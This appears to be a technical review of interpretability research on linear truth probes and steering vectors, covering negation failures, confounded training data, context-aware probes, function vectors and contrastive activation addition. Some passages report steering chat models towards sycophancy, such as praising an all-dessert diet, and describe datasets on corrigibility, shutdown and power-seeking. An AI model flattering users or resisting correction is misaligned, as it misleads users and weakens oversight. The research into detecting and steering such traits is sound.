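In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the probes caused the failure on negations. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. The probes failed on all six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They succeeded on four topics in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on five in the 70-billion-parameter version, and on all six in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version. The kind of probe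 made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues concluded that the inconsistency comes from weaker models rather than from the probes.

However, they used only one layer for each model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, that was layer 12, and the next study found quite different results a few layers later. Llama 2 7B may still be weak in this respect, since Marks and Tegmark also found that its activations clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty".

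Bao and colleagues also trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder in three of the six topics. They also transferred to trivia and exam questions, and on the exam questions they generally did better than probes trained on those questions. Including examples with wrong answers in the prompt hardly changed the scores.

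The probe is useful for filtering out wrong answers, but it misses most of them. In a practical test, Llama 3.1 8B generated 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of all answers were correct. Keeping only those that the probe classified as true raised this to 64%. The probe kept 80% of the answers, so these figures imply that it removed about 7% of the correct answers and 35% of the wrong ones.

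### Nine tasks, with a probe at every layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi varied the layer, the difficulty of the statements and the prompt. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each of nine tasks they collected 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, and trained a logistic probe on the last token at every layer.

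| Task | What it takes to judge the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich … |
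| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

The detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on F0 were nearly perfect on new F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements of F1, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10. They ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one, as they would if they detected whether the city and country matched. In the middle layers, the F0 probes worked on F1 as well.

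Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the variation between true and false statements each of the two Bürger directions explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

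These shares fit the formula above surprisingly well. If the two directions are perpendicular and the shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

which is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12, and becomes positive later. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in a different model. It also explains why Bao and colleagues got mixed results at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the two directions roughly cancel. And since Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer among F0, F1 and F2 in all four models, including the one with 2 billion parameters, a model does not need to be very large to have a consistent truth direction for simple facts.

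#### Statements that take several steps

Truth became readable later in the network, and less clearly, for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists. At layer 25, F0 probes transferred well to F1 and F2 but much worse to F4 and F5. Training on a closer task did not help. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, although a probe trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. A model can solve F3 by checking two facts, one for each city, even though the task looks like counting. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list one city at a time, probe performance dropped at three cities and fell little further at four or five.

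The activations on F4 contain information about whether the count is right, since a probe trained on F4 can find much of it, but a direction learned on simpler statements does not transfer. For the hardest arithmetic, even a probe trained on the task did poorly, so the problem may lie in the model. If a model has not worked out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) by the end of the equation, its activations contain no truth value for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, and the wrong results in their equations were at most 10 away from the right ones.

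*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that the gap between a full linear probe and a single truth direction widens with the share of facts that a model cannot produce. Harder statements in the counting tasks are also longer, so length may explain some of the decline.

#### Asking the model to judge

Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. The directions from different wordings of the question were similar to one another.

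In control experiments, replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Leaving out the word "Answer" left the directions close to those for bare statements, so the question alone was not enough to change them much. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence, while keeping "Answer:" at the end, also changed the directions, but less than the original prompt did.

Asking for a judgement improved some transfers. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC of A1 probes on the three simplest factual tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and A2 probes, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. The nonsense sentence did not produce this improvement. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in transfer from the counting tasks to the simple facts.

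A likely explanation is that after "Answer:" the model is preparing to output yes or no, whether the statement is about arithmetic or geography. The probe might then be detecting the upcoming answer rather than the truth of the statement, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. The distinction matters when a model answers falsely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a model always gives the prescribed answer in the training examples, a probe cannot learn to separate truth from that answer. The probe can then fail on new cases even though the truth is still linearly recoverable from the activations.

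### Other concepts also rotate

Like the direction for truth, the directions for other concepts might change greatly with depth, as they did in image classifiers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed differences in means at every layer for 17 concepts, including deception, urgency and sentiment, in 29 language models without instruction tuning. For each concept, Henry divided the network into stretches of layers, each around a peak in how well the examples separated. The directions at the start and end of a stretch had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285.

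Noisy estimates could also produce low similarities, so Henry split the examples in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer. The two directions had an average similarity of 0.97 across seven models. Henry measured this at the layers where the examples separated best. Estimates at the start of a stretch are probably noisier, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.97 and 0.285. The 0.285 figure also depends on where the stretch begins and ends, since the direction can rotate more over a longer stretch.

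The direction can rotate across layers even if the model keeps the early one. Layers add to the residual stream, so an early difference between the groups can stay in place while later layers add a perpendicular one. The similarity between the early direction and the total difference falls to 0.285 once the added part is about 3.4 times as long as the early one. A vector from an early layer would then still capture part of the difference in later layers, but it would miss most of it.

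Henry found that removing the direction just after a stretch reduced the separation of the examples more than removing the direction at its peak did in 69% of 493 combinations of model and concept. In comparisons with other layers at similar depth, the figure fell to 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance. These controls are more useful than the headline result for choosing a layer, because they indicate that later layers tended to work better whether or not they came at the end of a stretch.

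So truth is typical in depending on depth. Henry's results don't show whether the reversal under negation is also common, because Henry did not test each concept in contexts that reverse its surface cues. Henry also ignored the sign of the similarities, so a complete reversal between layers would have looked like no change.

### Failures of the probe and failures of the model

Some of the findings clearly reflect structure that the models learned in training, rather than a truth direction created by the probes. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones, the AUROC of their probes on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance level.

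When a truth probe transfers poorly to new kinds of statements, the cause is often the choice of training examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth. Probes trained on one kind often transferred poorly to another, but a probe trained on all of them performed well. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found better transfer after training on more than 40 datasets. Models seem to have some directions that work broadly and others that work for one kind of statement, and training a probe on a narrow set does not favor the broad ones. The narrow directions were more effective for steering.

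Results on negated statements depend on both the probe and the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers for negated statements about cities, before and after fine-tuning on example dialogues. The table gives the results for two models, converted to AUROC. The AUROC for the answers is calculated from how far the model leans towards "true".

| Model | Model's own answers | Probe trained on negated statements | Probe trained on simple statements |
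|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, before fine-tuning | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Apertus 8B, after | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Before fine-tuning, the activations contained enough information to classify the negated statements, and a probe trained on suitable examples found it. A probe trained on simple statements instead detected whether the city and country belong together, and it ranked most of the negated statements in the wrong order. At this stage, the errors could be attributed to the probe rather than the activations.

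But Apertus made the same kind of mistake in its own answers. Fine-tuning corrected both models' answers and the reversed predictions of the simple-statement probes. These probes were trained on the same statements with the same method as before, so the improvement must have come from the models. In OLMo 2, Laubrock traced part of it to the activations for the statement itself. Inserting these activations from layer 12 of the fine-tuned model into the original model transferred 82% of the improvement in its answers. Laubrock did not check whether the original models' answers tracked the association direction across statements, so it is unclear whether the probes and the models made mistakes for the same reason.

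## Grammatical number and toxicity across changing contexts

After truth probes failed on negated statements, researchers had to work out which surface property the probes had learned. Karlekar and colleagues deliberately introduced a confound, so they knew what a failed vector had probably learned. One of their concepts is grammatical number, which is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

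Language models seem to have a direction for grammatical number. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that BERT, an early transformer, relies on a linear encoding of the subject's number to conjugate verbs. The encoding starts at the subject's token and has moved to the verb's by the last layer. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that one attention head in Google's Gemma 2B, one of several that work in parallel in a layer, writes the subject's number to the last token along a single direction. The direction they found with English sentences also switched verbs between singular and plural in Spanish ones. So if a vector for number fails, the problem is more likely to be in how it was extracted than in the model.

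### Number tied to sentence type

In one type of sentence the subject stands alone ("The grandfather"), and in the other it has a relative clause attached ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In the training examples, 95% of the singular subjects stood alone and 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause. Guessing number from sentence type alone would therefore get 95% of the labels right. Karlekar and colleagues then tested each vector on three sets of new sentences: one with the same link between number and sentence type, one with no link, and one with the link reversed.

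In Ministral-3B, a small open model from Mistral, the difference in means was right 93.3% of the time on the first set, 50.0% on the second and 6.0% on the third, about what a pure sentence-type detector would score (95%, 50% and 5%). It had exactly the same three scores at two layers of GPT-2 and in Gemma 2B, which would be a strange coincidence if any of these vectors represented grammatical number.

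Karlekar and colleagues read the activation at the last token, which probably made the confound worse. In "The grandfather", the last token is the subject, while in the longer example it is the verb of the relative clause. Activations at nouns and verbs differ in many ways unrelated to number.

One line of algebra shows how this tilts the vector. Suppose the average activation is b + yc + ze, where y is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, z is 1 for relative clauses and 0 otherwise, c is the true direction for number, and e is the difference that the sentence type makes. Then

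μ₊ − μ₋ = c + (0.95 − 0.05)e = c + 0.9e

More training sentences would not help, because the factor 0.9 depends only on how often the two properties occur together. How much it distorts the score depends on the lengths of c and e. If c and e are perpendicular, changing the number moves the score by |c|², and changing the sentence type moves it by 0.9|e|². If e is also three times as long as c, changing the sentence type moves the score about eight times as much as changing the number.

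The algebra also suggests a simple fix, which is to compute the difference in means separately for each sentence type and average the two results, so that e cancels. Karlekar and colleagues did not test this, but it would have been a useful comparison because it needs the same information about contexts as their own method. The estimate would be noisy, though, because if half of the 600 training sentences were plural, only about 15 of them would combine a plural subject with a simple sentence.

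### Confounds that nobody planted

A confound of 95% is extreme, but similar ones can arise by accident. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where models had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. To steer a model towards better judgement, one might compare its activations when it gets contradictions right with those when it gets them wrong. But on these examples, the right answer is almost always "contradiction" and the wrong one "entailment". The resulting vector mostly represents the choice of answer, so it can override the model's answers without improving its reasoning. Using principal component analysis to find the vector did not avoid the problem, since steering with it cut accuracy on the entailment examples to 44.2%.

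*Probing the Probes* looked for confounds in ordinary photographs. It trained a probe for a concept such as "horse" in ResNet-50, collected 50 pictures that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing horses, and trained a second probe with those as the positive examples. The second probe's training data contained no horses, yet across 148 concepts such probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for normal probes. The two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

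This is a good reason not to accept a vector based on its accuracy alone. It is weaker evidence about how much of a normal probe is spurious, because the first probe was used to select the second one's examples, which would make the two somewhat similar whatever the first had learned.

### A shared direction with a correction for each context

Karlekar and colleagues call their remedy CARE, for Context-Aided Representation Extraction. It requires a label for the context of each training example, which here is the sentence type, and it works as follows:

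1. Start with one shared vector w₀ and one further vector w_z for each context z.
2. Remove from each w_z whatever lies along w₀, which leaves a correction perpendicular to the shared vector.
3. Scale the shared vector and the corrections to length 1, written ŵ₀ and ŵ_z.
4. Predict the probability of the concept as p = σ(ŵ₀ · h + ŵ_z · h + b), using the correction for the example's own context.
5. Adjust all the vectors together until the predictions fit the labels.

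The training objective can include two more terms. One requires each correction to predict the label by itself, and the other penalises the shared vector if it does worse in some contexts than in others. After training, the shared vector can be used alone, even if the context is unknown, or together with the correction if the context is known.

The table shows the accuracy of each method in Ministral-3B.

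| Method | Same link as in training | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 92.9% | 50.5% | 7.2% |
| Single probe, penalised for uneven errors | 92.6% | 50.6% | 7.8% |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.0% | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| CARE, shared direction and correction | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.1% |

The shared direction's 99.0% is higher than the sentence type alone could give, so the activations contained the number and the simpler methods missed it. The direction still lost almost 20 points when the link reversed. In Gemma 2B it fell further, to 68.5%. Karlekar and colleagues read a chat version of that model at layer 10, three layers before the head that Ferrando and Costa-jussà identified, so the activations there may have contained less information about number.

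The third row shows a probe that uses context labels in training but ends up as a single vector. Its training includes a penalty for making more mistakes in one sentence type than in the other. The penalty couldn't have helped much here, because a sentence-type detector is right 95% of the time in both types, so it would incur little penalty.

It is unclear why the shared direction does so much better. One possible explanation is that each correction learns the usual label for its sentence type, which leaves the shared direction free to learn number. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since adding the correction brings the sentence-type detector back, but a control experiment casts doubt on it. Karlekar and colleagues flipped half of the context labels at random, so that the labels carried no information. On the reversed test in Ministral-3B, the shared direction was still right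 75.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% for correct labels in the same series of runs. In GPT-2, its accuracy rose from 83.5% to 88.0%.

Karlekar and colleagues present this as robustness to labelling errors, which it is. It also means that knowing the contexts is probably not what rescues the shared direction in this task. Perhaps it is enough to make the predictor use two perpendicular directions of equal length. (The correct labels did play an indirect role, because Karlekar and colleagues had used them to choose the training settings.)

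### Toxicity across target groups

The toxicity task uses ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated toxic and benign statements about demographic groups. The context is the group a statement is about. In training, 65% of the statements were about LGBTQ people and 5% about each of seven other groups, including women, Mexicans and people with physical disabilities. The tests used the same mixture, an equal mixture, and seven mixtures in which each of the other groups in turn made up 65%.

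This change is milder than reversing a link, and accuracy fell less. In Ministral-3B, the difference in means was 78.3% accurate on the original mixture, 71.7% on the equal one, and 69.4% on average when another group dominated. CARE's shared direction was 87.2%, 83.1% and 79.0% accurate, respectively. It lost about as much accuracy as the difference in means, so its advantage here is better detection in general rather than better resistance to the shift. At layer 11 of GPT-2, the difference in means fell from 65.0% to 52.7%, which is close to guessing, while the shared direction only fell from 72.1% to 68.4%.

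Karlekar and colleagues also tested five groups that never appeared in training: Jewish, Latino, Muslim and Native American people, and people with mental disabilities. CARE has no correction for a new group, so it uses only its shared direction. The shared direction had the highest average accuracy at all three combinations of model and layer, and was the best method in 11 of 15 cases.

Steering gave a different ranking. Karlekar and colleagues had the models complete phrases such as "women are" while steering them towards toxicity, then used GPT-4o mini to judge the completions. The table shows the share judged toxic.

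| Model and layer | No steering | Difference in means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared | CARE, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 9 | 20.0% | 90.6% | 39.2% | 48.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 17.5% | 94.6% | 36.6% | 44.5% | 52.2% |
| Ministral-3B, layer 10 | 5.0% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.9% | 50.0% |

At layer 11 of GPT-2, the difference in means could barely detect toxicity in the equal mixture (54.2%), but it was by far the best at producing it. The algebra above makes this less surprising, because the vector c + 0.9e contains all of c. Adding it pushes the model towards the concept even if the e part makes its score useless for detection. Karlekar and colleagues also measured how far steering shifts probability from the original continuation to its opposite. Across number and toxicity, the difference in means had the strongest effect in 10 of the 12 tests on GPT-2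 and in none of the tests on the other models.

In Ministral-3B, the gap between the methods is smaller than it looks. All methods used the same steering strength, but CARE with a correction applies it along two perpendicular directions, so the total push is about 41% longer. The shared direction alone, with a push of the same length as the difference in means, did no better (44.9% versus 45.0%).

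### Confounds and different encodings

A vector might fail in a new context either because it contains a confound, like the relative clauses, or because the model represents the concept along different directions in different contexts. In the second case, even a perfectly balanced training set yields a compromise between those directions. A confound should be removed, but if the encoding differs between contexts, forcing the probe into one direction loses information about the concept.

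Karlekar and colleagues propose scoring each example with the correction for its own context, then with the correction for the other context, and comparing the accuracies. Suppose a concept lies along (1,1) in context A and along (1,−1) in context B. The shared direction is (1,0), and the corrections are (0,1) and (0,−1). A positive example (1,1) from context A scores 1 + 1 = 2 with its own correction but 1 − 1 = 0 with the other. A negative example (−1,−1) also scores 0 with the other correction, so the detector can't distinguish the two examples. If the concept lay along (1,0) in both contexts, swapping the corrections would make no difference.

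To test this on data where they knew the answer, they added concept directions of their own to real GPT-2 activations, which served as background noise. Swapping did almost no harm when all contexts shared one direction, a little when each context added something of its own, and a lot when the contexts' directions conflicted. When the directions conflicted, the best single probe was right only 57.7% of the time, compared with 92–96% for versions of CARE with corrections. A simpler method that first fits a shared probe and then adds corrections reached 92.8%, so having corrections matters much more than fitting them jointly with the shared probe.

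But the constructed data seem easier than real sentences. Ordinary logistic regression reached 99.7% on the reversed test when all contexts shared one direction, although it had collapsed on the real number task. Karlekar and colleagues did not report swap results for the real tasks, so the evidence there is only indirect. The correction was clearly harmful for number in Ministral-3B, which points to a confound. For toxicity, it raised accuracy on the original mixture from 63.9% to 75.5% at layer 9 of GPT-2, as one would expect if the model encoded toxicity differently for different groups, but lowered it from 87.2% to 79.8% in Ministral-3B. Some of this could be noise, because most groups had only about 18 of the 356 training statements.

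### A distribution instead of one vector

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, also replace the single vector, but they vary the training sample rather than the context. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" or "town", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a logistic probe on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then fitted a normal distribution to the probes' weights, with a mean and a variance for each dimension, and drew new vectors from it. They call the result a Gaussian Concept Subspace.

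The original probes for a concept had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another. Vectors drawn within one standard deviation of the mean had similarities above 0.93 and detected the concept about as well as the originals or better. These vectors would be expected to be alike and less noisy, since they lie close to the average of 1,000 probes.

The distribution measures how much a probe depends on which descriptions are sampled. But every sample comes from the same 10,000 descriptions, so a confound in them would affect all 1,000 probes, and the distribution would not have revealed the problem with the relative clauses.

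The steering results also show little benefit from a distribution. Zhao and colleagues asked Llama 2 for angry film reviews and steered it towards joy. They averaged the sampled vectors before steering, so they again used one vector. At its best strength, this average got a joy score of 2.98 from GPT-4o, compared with 3.02 for a single probe trained on all the data and 1.80 for the difference in means. The average did produce more coherent text than the single probe at those strengths.

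### Question formats and attention heads

A vector can also pick up the format of a question. If a prompt contains "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually continue with "dirty" without being told to give opposites. A function vector represents such a task. To find one, researchers take each attention head's average output on prompts with correct examples and insert it into prompts with scrambled examples. They then add up the average outputs of the few heads that most raise the probability of the right answer.

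Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors for seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals. They used open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. In four Llama and Qwen models, a relation's function vector from open-ended questions was nearly perpendicular to its vector from multiple-choice questions.

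They also searched for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, regardless of format. In all four models, none of the five heads that best met this criterion were among the five that most affected task performance. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the format-stable heads' outputs a Concept Vector. Since this report uses that term more broadly, the term here is "format-stable vector".

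In one steering test, the prompt to Llama 3.1 70B mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, followed by "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most, in percentage points, when the model was steered towards opposites.

| Questions used to extract the vector | Function vector | Format-stable vector |
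|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" is presumably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet". So the function vector from French questions encoded both the relation and the language, while the one from multiple-choice questions mostly encoded the answer format, a bracketed letter.

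Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors represent something like "opposites in multiple choice" rather than opposites in general. The steering results support this better than the angles do. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, function vectors for different relations in the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. If each vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part, all perpendicular to one another, the format part would make up about 90% of the squared length and the relation part 10%. Two vectors for the same relation in different formats would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, even if their relation parts were identical. Nearly perpendicular vectors could therefore still share a direction for the relation, along with a much larger format component that averaging has not removed.

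The format-stable vectors, however, hardly work when the prompt contains no examples of the relation, so they can strengthen a task the model is already doing but can't start one. When Opiełka and colleagues transferred head outputs from one format to another, the heads with the largest effect were again the ones used to build the function vectors. So the model doesn't seem to rely mainly on the most stable representation of a relation when it answers.

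In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between prompting with examples and prompting with written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital". The two methods shared only 7 of their 20 most important attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B, and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Smaller changes of format weaken vectors less. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings of each task. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a vector with a different wording lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points for plurals, opposites and past tenses. Once the task was known, cosine similarity added almost nothing to predictions of which vectors would transfer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026)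 likewise reports similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors from the same data but different types of prompt, although the vectors tended to work well on the same datasets. Nadaf's results do not contradict the failures with multiple choice, because all the wordings asked for an open-ended answer.

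## Behavioural traits of chat models and uneven steering

The vectors described so far mostly failed when the context changed, such as the sentence type or question format. Vectors for chat model behaviour can fail without such a change. A vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may make a model more sycophantic on one question and less on another from the same dataset.

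### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced the method that most of this work uses. They start from multiple-choice questions with two answers, of which only one shows the trait. For example, a question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, asks whether the model consents to speaking in more slang. They run the model on each question twice, appending the letter of a different answer each time, and record the activation at that letter. The vector is the average of the differences:

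v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n, with dᵢ = h(question i, trait answer) − h(question i, other answer)

The average of the paired differences equals the difference in means, but each pair also gives its own difference dᵢ, so researchers can check whether the differences are similar across pairs. The question's topic and wording cancel within each pair, while the answer letter cancels only in the average, and only if "A" is the trait answer in half of the pairs.

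Panickssery and colleagues steer a model by adding a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt. When a user suggested eating only dessert, the reply from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added, but declined to recommend the diet with the vector subtracted.

The experiments covered seven traits, with 290 to 1,000 pairs for each. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector raised the average probability of the trait answer for six of them, for example from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility and from 0.54 to 0.78 for hallucination. For most traits, steering had a further effect when a system prompt already asked for the trait. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed between 0.57 and 0.65 with steering, compared with 0.63 without it.

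Sycophancy was the exception. Its vector came from multiple-choice questions, but adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer to such questions from 0.63 to 0.60 in the larger model and from 0.69 to 0.62 in the smaller one. In the smaller model's open-ended answers, the same vector increased sycophancy as intended, raising the score that GPT-4 gave from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10.

The names of these vectors can also be misleading. Adding the "survival instinct" vector makes the model more willing to be switched off, because accepting shutdown is the target answer in the dataset.

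### Examples that move the wrong way

An average over test questions does not reveal how many of them the vector helped. To measure the effect on a single question, researchers compare the logits of the two answers, which are the model's raw scores for tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

m = logit(trait answer) − logit(other answer)

Δm = m with steering − m without steering

The logit difference m is the log-odds of the trait answer against the other one. At m = 0 the two are equally likely, and at m = 1 the trait answer gets 73% of their combined probability. An example is called anti-steerable if Δm is negative, meaning that steering towards the trait made the trait answer less likely.

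Under this definition, only the direction of the change in m matters. An example counts as anti-steerable if m falls from 3 to 2.9, even though the model still strongly prefers the trait answer, and as a success if m rises by just 0.01. A vector whose effects were pure noise would make about half of the examples anti-steerable, so a share of 50% means that the vector has no consistent effect on the trait, not that it reverses the trait.

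Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) carried out the first broad test of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them written by a language model, covering subjects from religious and political views to the desire for power. For each example, they measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. They call the line's slope the steerability, and they call examples with a negative slope anti-steerable.

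In several datasets, almost half of the examples had negative slopes. The slopes clustered around a high value for questions about accepting a new goal that is no more or less dangerous than the current one, but formed two separate clusters for questions about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

Part of the explanation is that the models were easier to steer towards some letters and words than others. The corrigibility vector worked better when the trait answer was "B", while a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was "A". Most datasets with yes-or-no answers were easier to steer towards "Yes". Suppose the slope is g + b when the trait answer is "A" and g − b when it is "B". If both cases are equally common, the average slope is g, however large b is. With g = 1 and b = 3, the slopes are 4 and −2, so half of the examples move the wrong way even though the average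 is 1.

Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters in the training data, which is the usual remedy for a confound. Balancing removes the letter from the average difference, but it cannot make the model respond equally to the vector for both letters. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between examples in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

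They also tested whether vectors still worked when a system prompt or user prompt told the model to show the trait or avoid it. The datasets that were easiest to steer mostly remained the easiest, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, but steering was weaker on average after the prompts changed. Vectors tended to transfer worse when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is inconvenient because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model would not show by itself.

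Datasets that were easier to steer in Llama also tended to be easier to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Repeating the search for the best layer on the least steerable datasets almost always gave the same layer as before, so a poor choice of layer does not explain their low scores.

### Seven kinds of prompt

When a dataset gives a vector that steers badly, prompts that bring out the trait more clearly might give a better one. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind. They built the training prompts from three components: an appended answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. They tried all seven combinations that include at least one component. For each dataset and combination, they computed a vector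 from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others, keeping the test format the same.

All seven prompt types moved the answers in the right direction on average, and none was clearly best. About a third of all examples were anti-steerable. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, but only from 29% to 43% across prompt types, so the dataset mattered much more than the prompt type.

Yet the cosine similarity between these vectors can be as low as 0.07 when they come from different kinds of prompt. Sampling noise cannot explain such low values, because vectors from the same kind of prompt had similarities above 0.99 with 200 or more examples.

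How can two nearly perpendicular vectors steer about equally well? Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer one possible answer. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation. For a small push v, the logits change by about Jv. If some other vector u has no effect on the logits, so that Ju = 0, then

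J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u steers exactly like v, however long u is. Two vectors could share a short effective part and differ in long parts that do nothing.

The algebra is sound for small changes to the activations, but it assumes that some directions have almost no effect on the output, and the main experiment tests this assumption only weakly. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors and found little change in the output, but one random vector that short would rarely have much effect in a space with thousands of dimensions.

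The explanation also fits poorly with a result in Braun's longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. If the vectors differed only in parts that don't affect the output, they would help and harm the same examples. Their success was highly correlated across datasets, often above 0.8, but the correlations across individual examples were much more mixed, and some were negative. So the seven vectors steer about equally well on average, but succeed partly on different questions.

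### Agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a dataset's steering vector works. The first is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences dᵢ and their mean v. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable examples.

A simple case shows why the mean alone is not enough. Suppose two sets of four difference vectors both have the mean (2,0). Suppose also that steering with a vector v changes each example's logit difference in proportion to v · dᵢ, where dᵢ is that example's difference vector. An example then responds well if v points along dᵢ.

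| | Aligned set | Scattered set |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (2,1), (2,−1), (2,1), (2,−1) | (2,8), (2,−8), (10,0), (−6,0) |
| Mean v | (2,0) | (2,0) |
| Cosine similarity with v | 0.89 for all four | 0.24, 0.24, 1, −1 |
| Agreement | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Effect of steering, v · dᵢ | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 20, −12 |
| Average effect | 4 | 4 |

A researcher who looked only at the vector or the average effect could not tell the two sets apart. But in the scattered set, one example in four moves the wrong way, and another moves five times as far as the average. The averages are equal because in both sets the average of v · dᵢ is v · v, the squared length of the mean. Under this assumption, steering therefore always works on average, whatever the individual differences are.

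The scatter also shows in the lengths. In the aligned set, a typical difference is 1.1 times as long as the mean. In the scattered set it is 4.1 times as long, because the differences largely cancel when averaged. The longer study found a ratio of about 2 in the most steerable real datasets and above 4 in the least steerable, so even the most steerable ones are much more scattered than the aligned set.

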